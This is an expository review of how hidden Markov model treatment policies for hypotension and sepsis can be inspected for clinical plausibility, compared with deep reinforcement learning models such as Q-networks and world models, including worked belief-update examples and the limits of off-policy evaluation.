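# Inspecting hidden Markov models for clinical plausibility, compared with deep reinforcement learning

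## Hidden Markov models, treatment policies and clinical plausibility

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a statistical model of a system that moves over time among a few conditions that are not observed directly but give rise to measurements. In medicine, the system is a patient, and the measurements are blood pressure readings, laboratory results and similar entries in the record. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods for learning which action to take at each step to get the best long-run result. Deep RL uses neural networks to do this. Researchers have used both approaches to turn hospital records into treatment advice.

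Suppose such a system recommends a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient in intensive care. Before acting on the recommendation, the intensivist wants to know whether the system's description of the patient makes medical sense. If the system contains an HMM, she can see which of the model's conditions the patient is most probably in, and which blood pressures, heart rates and urine volumes go with that condition. A typical deep RL system gives her a score for each possible treatment but no such description of the patient. *POPCORN* (Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2020), a study of low blood pressure in intensive care, counted this difference as an advantage of the HMM. The size of the advantage is less clear, since a clinician may find a wrong model sensible and may have other ways of examining a neural network.

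### Low blood pressure and the records of its treatment

Hypotension is low blood pressure, and acute hypotension can deprive the organs of blood. Clinicians track it using mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, measured in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). A common cause is sepsis, which *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020) describes as life-threatening organ dysfunction due to a dysregulated response to infection. Clinicians also monitor lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. The two main treatments for hypotension are intravenous fluids, which add volume to the circulation, and vasopressors.

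Guidelines partly settle how to use fluids and vasopressors. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), an international effort to set standards for sepsis care, recommends an initial MAP target of 65 mmHg for septic shock over higher targets, and suggests 60 to 65 mmHg for patients aged 65 or over. It suggests at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, then vasopressors if the hypotension persists, with norepinephrine as the first drug and repeated lactate measurements as a guide. Much of this advice is based on weak evidence. The panel rates its certainty about giving fluids before vasopressors as very low, and it accepts either a liberal or a restrictive fluid strategy for patients whose circulation is still poor after the initial fluids. This leaves a good deal of room for a method that could learn from past cases how much of each treatment a patient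 needs.

The past cases often come from MIMIC, a public database of anonymised intensive care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Futoma and colleagues used its third version, MIMIC-III, as did *Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) six years later. *medR* (2026) uses the newer MIMIC-IV, and its sepsis data cover 7,501 patients with 46 recorded features each. It divides fluids and vasopressors into five dose levels each, which gives 25 possible treatments at each step. This grid has remained in use as algorithms have changed. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) also uses 25 joint actions, although its policies come from language models.

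### How a hidden Markov model describes a patient

*DPVis* (2019), a visualisation tool for clinical researchers, uses a medical interpretation of the HMM. The model represents a disease as a fixed number of typical states, which the patient moves among step by step, and treats the measurements as manifestations of the underlying state. The researchers choose the number of states. "Markov" means that the patient's next state depends only on the present one, not on earlier ones.

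In a standard HMM, the probabilities of moving between states stay fixed over time. This is a poor fit for intensive care, where treatment is meant to change them. Bengio and Frasconi's *An Input Output HMM Architecture* lets both the transitions and the measurements depend on an outside input at each step, which in a medical model is the treatment. *Mixture of Input-Output Hidden Markov Models for Heterogeneous Disease Progression Modeling* (2022) applies the idea to Parkinson's disease, with the patient's medication as the input.

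The version that Futoma and colleagues use consists of three formulas. Write $s_t$ for the hidden state at time $t$, $a_t$ for the treatment given then, and $o_{t,d}$ for measurement number $d$, say MAP. The model is

$$p(s_0=k)=\tau_{0k},$$

$$p(s_{t+1}=k \mid s_t=j,\,a_t=a)=\tau_{ajk},$$

$$p(o_{t+1,d}\mid s_{t+1}=k,\,a_t=a)=\mathcal{N}(\mu_{akd},\,\sigma^2_{akd}).$$

The top line gives the probability that a patient starts in state $k$. The middle line gives the transition probabilities. If $\tau_{ajk}$ equals 0.3 for a low vasopressor dose, state 2 and state 4, then a patient in state 2 who receives that dose has a 30 per cent chance of being in state 4 an hour later. The bottom line gives the emission distribution, which describes the values a measurement takes in a given state after a given treatment. This is a bell curve with mean $\mu_{akd}$ and variance $\sigma^2_{akd}$. Many clinical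 measurements have a long tail of high readings, which a bell curve fits badly, so Futoma and colleagues took logarithms of the measurements first.

The model has five states, 20 treatments (four fluid levels by five vasopressor levels) and nine measurements. That makes 500 transition probabilities, and 100 bell curves for MAP alone. This is a lot to inspect, but the model is a white box, which means that each number can be described in a sentence, such as "average MAP in state 3 after a high dose of fluid".

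No one defines the states in advance. The usual fitting procedure, expectation-maximisation, starts with a guess at the model's parameters. It computes how probable each state was at each moment of each patient's record, re-estimates the parameters from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates change little. This produces states numbered one to five. A person may later give a state a name such as "shock" if they recognise it from the emission distributions.

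*Mixture of Input-Output Hidden Markov Models for Heterogeneous Disease Progression Modeling* gives three reasons why such models suit disease data: they can learn from small datasets, they handle missing values in a principled way, and people can relate the states to particular symptoms. However, Zhuang, Park and colleagues (2025) point out in *Advancing Precision Oncology Through Modeling of Longitudinal and Multimodal Data* that HMMs assume regular sampling, which clinical data often lack, and that forcing the data into equal time steps can introduce errors and lose information. Futoma and colleagues use one-hour steps. For convenience, they also assume that the nine measurements are independent of each other once the state and the treatment are known.

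However, an input-output HMM is not necessarily readable by a person. In Bengio and Frasconi's original design, each state has one neural network that computes the transition probabilities and another that computes the outputs. The model in *POPCORN* is readable because it allows only a short list of treatments and keeps a plain table of numbers for each.

For each patient, the model gives a belief, which is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state, that sum to one. The belief is updated every hour in two steps. First, the transition table for the treatment just given moves probability between states. Then the new measurements raise the probability of states whose emission distributions make the observed values likely and lower the probability of the others. A laboratory value that wasn't measured is left out of this step, so nobody has to guess it. Under the model's assumptions,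 the belief contains everything in the patient's history that matters for the future.

### From a description to a treatment policy

Recommending treatment requires a policy as well as a description of the patient. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from the patient's history to the next treatment decision. Comparing policies requires a reward, a number that expresses how desirable the result of each step is. Futoma and colleagues developed their reward with a critical care physician. It reaches its maximum of 1 if the next MAP is at least 65 mmHg and falls to 0 for a MAP under 30, with some allowance for patients who are still producing enough urine. The value of a policy is the expected sum of these rewards over the stay, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$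 between 0 and 1 for each step of delay.

An input-output HMM with rewards attached is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1996), in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, brought methods from operations research to the problem of choosing actions in such a setting. The difficulty is that the best treatment depends on a state that the decision-maker cannot see. A POMDP policy therefore starts from the belief. In the planning method that Futoma and colleagues adapted, the value of a belief $b$ is

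$$V(b)=\max_{\alpha}\; b\cdot\alpha,$$

where each $\alpha$ is a list with one number per hidden state and has a treatment attached to it. The policy multiplies the belief by each list and takes the treatment whose list gives the largest total. In *POPCORN* the maximum is softened, so that the output is a probability for each of the 20 treatments.

This approach is model-based, meaning that it first learns how patients respond and then plans treatment. Model-free methods skip the first step and learn the value of treatments directly. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare*, argue that medicine has good reason to prefer model-based methods, because researchers can collect only limited new data on patients and prior knowledge about a disease can partly make up for that. Their example is type 1 diabetes, where physiologists already know a good deal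 about how the body regulates glucose. Most of the medical work that Futoma and colleagues surveyed was still model-free. They suggest that researchers doubted they could learn accurate models from noisy biological data.

The best-known model-free design is the deep Q-network. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained one on 17,898 patients from MIMIC-III. They cut each stay into four-hour windows and summarised each window as 48 numbers, among them age, laboratory values, vital signs and fluid output. These 48 numbers enter a neural network with two hidden layers of 128 units each, and 25 numbers come out, one for each combination of fluid and vasopressor dose. Each output estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total discounted reward to come if the patient in condition $s$ receives treatment $a$ now and the best available treatment at every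 later step. The policy is simply to pick the treatment with the highest number. (In this literature "state" usually means the recorded numbers themselves. In an HMM it means the unobserved condition behind them.)

Training pushes each output towards a target,

$$Q_{\text{target}} = r+\gamma\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

which is the reward that followed in the record plus the discounted value of the best treatment in the next window. Raghu and colleagues gave a reward of +15 if the patient survived and −15 if not, with smaller rewards and penalties along the way for changes in lactate and in the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure. Inside their network one stream of computation rates the patient's overall condition and another the advantage of each treatment, so a curious clinician could at least extract a single figure for how well the patient is doing. None of the outputs, however,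 is a blood pressure, a lactate level or any other quantity that she could compare with the monitor an hour later.

### Judging a policy from old records

Treating many patients with a policy and counting the outcomes would test it directly, but as Gottesman and colleagues write, no one wishes to experiment with patients' lives without evidence that the new strategy may be better than current practice. Researchers therefore use past records both to learn policies and to evaluate them. Those records reflect the behaviour policy, which is how clinicians treated patients at the time. *Off-policy evaluation* uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well another would do. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that this is difficult because medical records contain only limited samples of the possible pairings of condition and treatment.

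A common technique, importance sampling, gives each past patient a weight that grows with how closely the actual treatment followed the new policy. For patient $n$ the weight is

$$w_n=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{beh}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

the product, over all decisions in the stay, of the probability of the recorded treatment under the new policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. A weighted average of the outcomes then estimates the value of the new policy. The multiplication is what makes trouble. If the clinicians chose a treatment half the time and the new policy would choose it nine times in ten, the ratio is 1.8, which seems harmless. Thirteen such ratios in a row give a weight above 2,000. And if the new policy always insists on a single treatment, one disagreement anywhere in the stay makes the weight zero and the patient disappears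 from the calculation.

The effective sample size measures the damage. It is roughly the number of patient records on which the estimate really rests, and the usual approximation is

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}.$$

Ten patients with equal weights give an effective sample size of 10. If one of them has a weight of 91 and the others have 1 each, the effective sample size drops to about 1.2, and the estimate depends almost entirely on that one patient.

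Real studies come close to this. Gottesman and colleagues found that, of the 3,855 patients in their test data, on average only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Even a policy that always chose the physicians' most common treatment left only 167 with a non-zero weight. The 25 also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals against 13 in the full data. With one estimator, a policy of never treating anybody appeared to beat all the others, because the only patients whose records matched it were those well enough to need no treatment. The problem persists in larger datasets. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated policies on 44,894 stroke patients and found an effective sample size of 0.21 per cent, or roughly 94 people.

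Much of the interest in inspection comes from numbers this small. Gottesman and colleagues recommend consulting expert clinicians and the medical literature when the quantitative evaluation is inconclusive, and they want the experts to examine every stage of the learning process as well as the final policy.

### What a plausibility check looks at

Clinical plausibility is agreement with medical knowledge, and a clinician can look for it in a system's states, predictions or recommendations.

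To check the states, a doctor can ask whether each one corresponds to a recognisable kind of patient. A state with a MAP around 50, high lactate and very little urine looks like shock. A state with the same MAP but normal lactate and plenty of urine would need an explanation. Futoma and colleagues invited this sort of check by plotting their model's MAP distributions for every state and treatment.

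Futoma and colleagues gave their models the first 12 hours of a stay and had them predict the measurements for up to 12 more hours. A prediction can be obviously implausible, for instance if it lies outside the range of values seen in living patients. It can also be wrong in a subtler way, for instance if the predicted response to a drug goes in the wrong direction. Unlike states, predictions can be checked against recorded measurements, at least for the treatment the patient actually received.

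Recommendations are compared with guidelines and with what clinicians do. When Gottesman and colleagues applied a standard algorithm to sepsis, the policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the highest SOFA scores, which makes little clinical sense. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, while hardly any had gone untreated, so the rarely tried option looked better. Sicker patients receive stronger treatment, which then looks harmful, a distortion epidemiologists call confounding by indication. Raghu and colleagues found it reassuring that their network prescribed vasopressors sparingly, as physicians do, but they cautioned against relying on the network for patients with high SOFA scores, for whom it had few data.

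A policy's recommendations can pass a check even if its states make no clinical sense, and sensible states can still lead to poor recommendations. It therefore matters whether a study showed its clinicians the states, the recommendations or both.

Plausibility also differs from accuracy, which is agreement with data. A model may correctly predict that patients on high vasopressor doses will have low blood pressure in the next hour, because that is the pattern in the records. A clinician who took this for the effect of the drug would conclude that vasopressors lower blood pressure, when in fact they raise it.

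A high estimated value does not establish that a policy benefits patients. In Rhee's stroke data, a conventional evaluation scored a learned policy for blood-thinning drugs 0.0069 higher than the physicians on the study's value scale (p = 0.048), and adding a penalty for early deterioration widened the lead to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). But the reward depended on the patient's disability after three months, which largely reflects the initial severity of the stroke. Once Rhee subtracted the part of the reward that was predictable from the patient's condition at baseline, the lead shrank to 0.0025 and was no longer distinguishable from zero (p = 0.291). Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, places clinical review of the states, treatments and rewards on the lowest of six rungs of evidence, and prospective studies in actual care on the fifth. Zhao also warns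 that a plausible explanation found after the fact is not evidence that a system has the causes right.

Checking a policy against medical knowledge is also limited by how well supported that knowledge is, and the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's own ratings show that some of it is weakly supported. A policy that recommends minimal treatment for the sickest patients is easy to judge, but two competent intensivists may disagree about whether a patient who has already had 30 millilitres per kilogram of fluid should get more fluid or a vasopressor. Learned policies were supposed to help with this kind of decision.

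Futoma and colleagues claimed mainly that their model could be inspected, and they called their plots exploratory. They wrote that such visualisations were "only possible due to the whitebox nature of our HMM-based approach", in contrast with methods such as deep RL. Their HMM differs from a deep Q-network in both size and task. It has some 2,300 transition and emission parameters, each with a stated meaning, while a deep Q-network has tens of thousands of weights without one. The HMM also predicts measurements, whereas the Q-network only scores treatments. These two differences need not occur together. A large neural network can learn to forecast blood pressure, and a clinician can judge plots of its forecasts. A model-free method can use a small table with one row for each group of patients, but the table will still contain no blood pressures. If the plots depended more on the HMM's task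 than on its size, "whitebox" is the wrong name for what made them possible.

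## What can be read from a hidden Markov model and not from a deep policy

The HMM in *POPCORN* would fit on a spreadsheet. Its five states, 20 treatments and nine measurements give 900 means and 900 variances, so a clinician checking every emission distribution would have 900 bell curves to inspect, 100 for each measurement. Only 400 of the 500 transition probabilities are free, because the five in each row sum to one. Futoma and colleagues also estimated a reward for each pairing of state and treatment, adding 100 numbers.

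A person can read all 900 curves, though it is tedious, and will then have seen the entire emission model. Whether this is worth the effort depends on what the numbers mean and which medical mistakes a reader could find in them.

### From fitted numbers to clinical units

The fitted means are not in mmHg. Futoma and colleagues added 1 to each measurement, took its logarithm and rescaled the result to have mean zero and variance one. If $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logged MAP values, a fitted mean $\mu$ converts back to

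$$x=e^{\,m+s\mu}-1.$$

If $m=4.3$ and $s=0.2$, fitted means of −1, 0 and 1 correspond to pressures of about 59, 73 and 89 mmHg. These pressures are medians rather than means, because a distribution that is symmetrical on the log scale has a longer upper tail in mmHg.

The treatments also have units. The highest fluid level covers one to two litres within the hour, and the highest vasopressor level covers 40 to 150 micrograms per kilogram per hour, after the different drugs are converted to a common scale. With these units, an intensivist can agree or disagree with a single parameter.

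Other designs have fewer distributions to inspect. Li, Komorowski and Faisal (2018), in *The Actor Search Tree Critic (ASTC) for Off-Policy POMDP Learning*, built a POMDP for sepsis in which the measurements depend on the patient's state but not directly on the treatment, reasoning that the measurements reveal far more about the state than the drug does. With five states, such a model would have five distributions per measurement instead of 100. The drawback is that a drug can change the measurements only by moving the patient to another state.

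### Seven checks

The easiest check is whether each distribution, including its tails, stays within the range of values seen in living patients. For example, a MAP distribution with an unremarkable median of 59 mmHg has about 5 per cent of its values above 260 mmHg if its standard deviation on the log scale is 0.9. A short program can find such cases without a clinician.

A clinician can also rank the five states by severity, using MAP, lactate and urine output in turn. The three rankings should roughly agree, since failing circulation lowers pressure and urine output and raises lactate. They may disagree without the model being wrong, because a state with normal pressure and hardly any urine could describe patients with chronic kidney failure. The model of Li and colleagues allows a further test because it includes discharge and death as end states, which the records show directly. The states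 with the worst measurements should also be the most likely to lead to death. The *POPCORN* model doesn't allow this test because it has no end states.

States also need to differ from each other. Two bell curves that each have a standard deviation of 9 mmHg share about 27 per cent of their area if their means are 20 mmHg apart, and about 91 per cent if the means are 2 mmHg apart. In the second case, the states can hardly be told apart by MAP. If the other eight measurements overlap as much, the model does not really have five distinct states, and its policy will recommend similar treatment for most patients.

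The response to dose takes more work, because the effect of a treatment is spread over two tables. Write $m_{ak}$ for the average MAP, in mmHg, in state $k$ after treatment $a$. For a patient now in state $j$, the predicted average for the next hour is

$$\sum_k \tau_{ajk}\,m_{ak}.$$

In a model with two states, shock and stable, a patient in shock who receives no drugs might have a 10 per cent chance of becoming stable within the hour. If the average pressures in the two states are 55 and 75 mmHg, the predicted pressure is 57. With a high vasopressor dose, the chance of becoming stable rises to 40 per cent and the averages to 58 and 78, so the predicted pressure is 66. Of the 9 mmHg increase, 3 come from the change in the emission distributions and 6 from the change in the transition table. Someone who looks only at plots of the emissions will underestimate the response, and could get its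 direction wrong if the drug shifts the emissions and the transitions in opposite directions. If the model predicts that a vasopressor lowers pressure, the cause may be confounding by indication rather than a fault in the fitting.

Transition probabilities determine how long patients stay in a state. If the hourly chance of remaining there is $p$, the expected stay is

$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

hours. A chance of 0.9 gives 10 hours. A chance of 0.5 gives two hours, which would be short for septic shock, and 0.99 gives 100 hours, longer than the 72 that the study covers. Each state has 20 such figures, one per treatment, and each assumes that the treatment stays the same throughout. The formula also exposes an assumption that a clinician may dislike. The chance of leaving is the same in every hour, however long the patient has already been in the state. With $p=0.9$, the most common length of stay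 is a single hour, yet 35 per cent of stays last more than 10.

Some transitions should almost never happen. Creatinine and bilirubin, which rise when the kidneys and liver fail, are among the nine measurements, and neither returns to normal within an hour. A high probability of moving from a state with very high values to one with normal values would suggest that the states reflect something other than the patient's condition, such as gaps in the laboratory results. Li and colleagues built part of this expectation into their model by giving higher probabilities, before fitting, to transitions between states with similar measurements. They also allowed for transitions that never occurred in their data. These choices are sensible when data are scarce, but they weaken the check because some of the plausibility comes from the modelling assumptions rather than the data.

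The last check compares forecasts with records that the model has not seen. To forecast, the model uses the transition table to update its belief about the patient's state once for each hour ahead, then averages the emission distributions, weighted by that belief. A useful baseline is the forecast that the last measured value will continue. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models*, found that this baseline does comparatively well over short periods, so a small error one hour ahead is weak evidence for a model. *Medical world models* (2026), a review, cautions that the future in a patient's record mixes biology with artefacts of how hospitals observe patients. A model can therefore forecast more accurately by learning how a ward monitors its patients. Two models with quite different states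 may also forecast about equally well, so this check cannot always distinguish between them.

### A belief update by hand

The emission distributions matter because they determine how the model interprets each new reading. With the notation of the model, the new belief is

$$b_{t+1}(k)\;\propto\;p(o_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1}=k,\,a_t)\,\sum_j \tau_{a_t jk}\,b_t(j),$$

where the sign $\propto$ means that the results are rescaled to sum to one. The sum on the right is the transition step and the factor before it is the measurement step.

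Suppose MAP has a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 8 in the shock state, and a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 10 in the stable state. An hour ago, the model put the patient's probability of shock at 0.2. Under the current treatment, a patient in shock stays there with probability 0.9, and a stable patient goes into shock with probability 0.15. Before the new MAP reading, the probability of shock is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.30.

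The monitor now shows 62 mmHg. The height of the shock curve at 62 is 0.0340 and the height of the stable curve is 0.0171, so the reading is about twice as likely in shock. The updated probability is

$$\frac{0.30\times 0.0340}{0.30\times 0.0340+0.70\times 0.0171}\approx 0.46.$$

If the fitting procedure had put the mean for shock at 50 instead of 55, the shock curve at 62 would be only 0.0162 high, slightly lower than the stable curve, and the probability of shock would be 0.29. The same reading, though below the usual target of 65, would then be faint evidence against shock. A clinician would be unlikely to notice the mistake from the plots, because an average MAP of 50 is believable for a patient in shock. Inspection is good at catching a mean of 5 or 105, but much worse at catching errors of a few mmHg, which can matter just as much for a patient near the boundary.

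Each measurement multiplies the odds of shock by its own factor. The MAP reading raised the odds from 0.43 to 0.85. If the lactate value is three times as likely in shock as in the stable state, the odds rise to 2.55, or a probability of 0.72. A clinician who disagrees with the belief can see how much each measurement contributed to it. Multiplying the factors assumes that the measurements are independent within a state. If two of them reflect the same underlying problem, the model counts that problem twice.

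### From the belief to a treatment

Alpha-vectors are the lists $\alpha$ in the planning formula $V(b)=\max_\alpha b\cdot\alpha$. *Optimal sequential decision-making for error propagation mitigation in digital twins* (2026), which applies the same method in engineering, describes each one as the value of one choice of action for each possible true state.

Suppose, in the same example, that the vector for a vasopressor is 6 for shock and 7 for stable, and the vector for no drug is 3 and 9. At a belief of 0.46 in shock, the vasopressor scores 0.46 × 6 + 0.54 × 7 = 6.54 and no drug scores 6.24, so the policy recommends the vasopressor. The two scores are equal at a belief of 0.40. The 5 mmHg error in the emission mean lowers the belief to 0.29, where the vasopressor scores 6.71 and no drug scores 7.26, so the policy recommends no drug instead.

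With two states, this policy is a simple rule to give the vasopressor if the probability of shock is above 40 per cent. The vectors are much harder to judge. The 6 is the expected total discounted reward if the patient is in shock, receives the vasopressor now and is then treated according to the best plan. An hour at the target pressure earns a reward of 1, so the 6 is equivalent to six such hours after discounting. No bedside measurement corresponds to this number, so to decide whether it should have been 5, a clinician would have to work through the transition tables, the rewards, the discount factor and all later treatments, as well as the emission distributions, because future readings will change future beliefs.

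There can also be a great many vectors. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, give the worst case for exact planning. If the plan for $t-1$ steps needs $N$ vectors, the plan for one more step may need

$$|A|\,N^{|Z|},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of treatments and $|Z|$ the number of possible observations. With 20 treatments and just two observations, say low and normal pressure, 20 vectors become 8,000 after one further step and 1.28 billion after two. Many are redundant and a program can discard them, but exact planning still becomes infeasible beyond a few dozen states. Tracking the belief is far easier. Pineau and colleagues mention robots that do it in real time over a million states.

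Practical methods therefore plan only for a selected set of beliefs and keep at most one vector for each. Pineau and colleagues proved that the resulting error is at most

$$\frac{(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest rewards and $\delta$ is the greatest distance from any belief to the nearest selected one. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is $100\,\delta$, while no policy can earn more than 10 in total. To guarantee an error below 1, every possible belief would need a selected one within a distance of 0.01. The method often does well with far fewer points, but the guarantee is then of little use.

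*POPCORN* adds approximations that a plot of emission distributions does not show. Because MAP is continuous, the planner draws sample observations and groups those that lead to the same vector. During training, it reuses the vectors from one model update to the next and refreshes them only partly. Futoma and colleagues found that the vectors could come to depend on very outdated parameters, so they occasionally restarted the planning from scratch, for instance every 250 or 500 updates.

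One partial remedy is to list what the policy recommends for each state when the belief is certain that the patient is in that state. Five states give five recommendations, such as "low vasopressor dose, no fluid" for state 2, and a clinician can compare each one with the state's emission distribution. The list is less informative for real patients, because the belief is usually spread over several states.

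Li and colleagues chose a policy that makes the in-between cases readable too. Their average dose is a weighted sum,

$$\text{dose}=\sum_k u_k\,b(k),$$

so each weight $u_k$ is simply the dose for a patient who is certainly in state $k$, and an uncertain patient gets the corresponding average. If the weights are 0 for stable and 20 for shock, a belief of 0.46 gives a dose of 9.2. This is as easy to read as an emission mean, although working out why the algorithm arrived at 20 is as hard as before. The simplicity also has a medical cost, because the policy cannot give an uncertain patient anything other than the average, even where a cautious clinician would wait for another reading.

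### What a Q-network contains

In the sepsis network of Raghu and colleagues, the connections into the two hidden layers alone have 48 × 128 + 128 × 128 = 22,528 weights. One weight might multiply the patient's lactate by 0.03 before a hidden unit adds the result to 47 other terms. The unit halves the total if it is negative, then passes it to all 128 units of the next layer, each of which combines it with 127 other totals. Nobody can judge whether 0.03 is too high or too low, because the weight has no unit of measurement and its effect on the recommendation depends on thousands of other weights.

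The deep policy's outputs can be read as expected rewards. Values of 9.8 for a low vasopressor dose and 9.1 for a high one rank the two treatments but do not predict blood pressure.

Such values can be translated into estimates of mortality. In *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) estimated values for the treatment physicians had given, sorted them into bins and calculated the mortality in each. Higher values went with lower mortality, and the curve relating the two implied an average mortality of 13.9 per cent, against 13.7 per cent in the test data. This suggests the values are a reasonable indicator of risk. The researchers then used the same curve to estimate mortality under two learned policies, at 12.8 and 11.2 per cent. Recorded deaths cannot confirm these estimates, because nobody had followed the policies.

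None of the seven checks applies directly to such a network, because it has no states to rank or separate, has no transition probabilities, and does not forecast measurements. That leaves studying its recommendations from outside, for instance by fitting a decision tree that imitates them.

### Size and task

The HMM's two advantages over a Q-network, parameters with a stated meaning and predicted measurements, also occur separately in other designs.

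The same *Continuous State-Space Models* paper also contains a readable model that does not predict what happens after treatment. Raghu and colleagues sorted the patients' four-hour windows into 1,250 clusters of similar measurements and stored one value for each cluster and each of the 25 treatments. A clinician can look up the average measurements of any cluster and see which treatments score well there. These averages describe the patient's current state, and the table contains nothing about the patient's blood pressure after treatment. The table has 31,250 entries, more than the number of weights in the network's two hidden layers. It is easier to read than the network because each entry has a stated meaning. Its size has little to do with this, although a table with 50 rows would be quicker to check than one with 1,250.

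In the opposite case, a large network predicts the patient's course. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and Singh trained networks to forecast how a patient's recorded variables would change over the next four hours. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, had the lowest average squared error, at 0.122, compared with 0.171 for an ordinary network and 0.195 for a linear formula. They still chose the ordinary network because the recurrent one forecast badly early in the stay. They then plotted simulated courses of the SOFA score, called roll-outs, beside the recorded scores. A clinician can judge these plots without understanding the network's weights. Some roll-outs followed the general trend and others did not, and accuracy fell as they grew longer.

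Newer systems usually compress the patient's history into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and make their forecasts in that form. In *medDreamer*, Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025) trained a model of this kind, called a world model, on data from 21,233 patients with sepsis. Its latent state combines a memory of 256 numbers with 32 random variables. None of these is labelled, so one might follow kidney function or nothing that a doctor would recognise. Another part of the model converts the latent state back into clinical measurements, and Xu and colleagues show that the reconstructed mean blood pressure tracks the recorded values even when many readings are missing. This is a weaker test than a forecast, because the model had already received the available readings. The treatments come from a separate policy network, trained partly on simulated patient courses, so a plausible blood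 pressure curve does not explain a recommendation. Similarly, the HMM's emission distributions do not explain the recommendations that come from its alpha-vectors.

Lee and colleagues also tested how their model responds to treatment. It has 4.39 million parameters and a latent state of 128 numbers, which a linear formula translates into measurements. For each of five kinds of treatment, including vasopressors and fluids, they matched treated patients with similar untreated ones. They then simulated giving the treatment to the untreated patients and compared the predicted changes with the observed differences between the groups. In MIMIC-IV, the average correlation was 0.40 when the simulated and observed treatments were the same and 0.25 when they were different (p = 0.017). The model modestly passes this statistical version of the dose-response check, which covers only whether a treatment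 was given because the model does not record doses.

Their model also has a weakness that is visible in its formula. The next latent state is

$$\hat z_{t+1}=z_t+F(z_t,a_t)\,(z_t-z_{t-1}),$$

where $F$ is a matrix that depends on the patient's state and the treatment. The treatment acts only by changing the effect of the latest movement, $z_t-z_{t-1}$. If the patient has been steady, that movement is close to zero and no treatment makes much difference. In this model, a vasopressor would do almost nothing for a patient whose condition had been constant at a MAP of 55. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the limitation. An intensivist could object to it without running any simulations, so even a deep model is not entirely closed to reading.

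If changing one treatment setting barely alters a deep model's forecast, the reason may be only that the training data contained no such combination of settings. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), a review, describes an audit of 945,707 patient-hours from MIMIC-IV in which some components of treatment, such as the settings of a dialysis circuit, always occurred together. Changing a single ventilator setting moved the predicted state less than substituting the complete settings of a comparable patient.

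Some deep models keep a belief about the patient but do not forecast measurements. *OICycle* (Fartiyal, Freire and colleagues, 2026) represents the belief as 512 means and 512 variances, with no explicit list of states, transition model or observation model. It is trained to predict which interventions clinicians will order next, when the next episode of care will come and whether the patient will die in it. The researchers chose not to predict observations because notes, images and thousands of codes contain much detail that is irrelevant to decisions, and because a test result exists only if someone ordered the test. Using the patient's history raised a measure of correctly predicted interventions from 0.253 to 0.347. But a clinician can read "46 per cent shock" in an HMM's belief and nothing equivalent in 512 unnamed means. The model mainly predicts what doctors will do, so its agreement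 with doctors would show that it has learned clinical routine.

| | Predicts the patient's measurements | Does not predict measurements |
|---|---|---|
| **Small, or a table whose entries have stated meanings** | HMM of Futoma and colleagues: all seven checks | Value table of Raghu and colleagues: patient groups and treatment scores |
| **Large neural network** | Forecasting network of Raghu and colleagues, medDreamer of Xu and colleagues, model of Lee and colleagues: range, response to treatment, forecasts | Q-network of Raghu and colleagues: recommendations and scores; OICycle of Fartiyal and colleagues: expected interventions, timing and mortality |

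Three of the seven checks therefore carry over to a deep model that predicts measurements, if someone runs the roll-outs. The other four need a short list of states, which these models do not have. Even the three shared checks are more conclusive for an HMM. Its predicted average MAP after a given treatment is a weighted average of five numbers, so it cannot fall outside their range for any patient, and a clinician who has checked the five has covered every case. A thousand sensible roll-outs from a deep network do not show that its prediction for the next patient will be sensible. The word "whitebox" describes the HMM's complete list of five numbers better than it describes the plots.

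## Why a readable model can still be wrong

A clinician can check every number in a five-state HMM and still not know whether patients really fall into those states. The fitting procedure only finds states that make the recorded measurements probable. More than one set of states may do this, and even the set that fits best may be a poor basis for choosing treatment.

### Whether the data can settle the states

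The states in a hidden Markov model are numbered arbitrarily. Swapping all the parameters of states 2 and 4 leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so a model with five states has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 equivalent versions. Statisticians call this label switching. It causes no problems within one model, but state 3 in one fit may not resemble state 3 in another.

Even if we ignore how the hidden states are numbered, the data may not determine the model's parameters. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) defines a model as identifiable if different parameters always give the measurements different probabilities. This definition assumes that researchers know those probabilities exactly, as if they had data from infinitely many patients.

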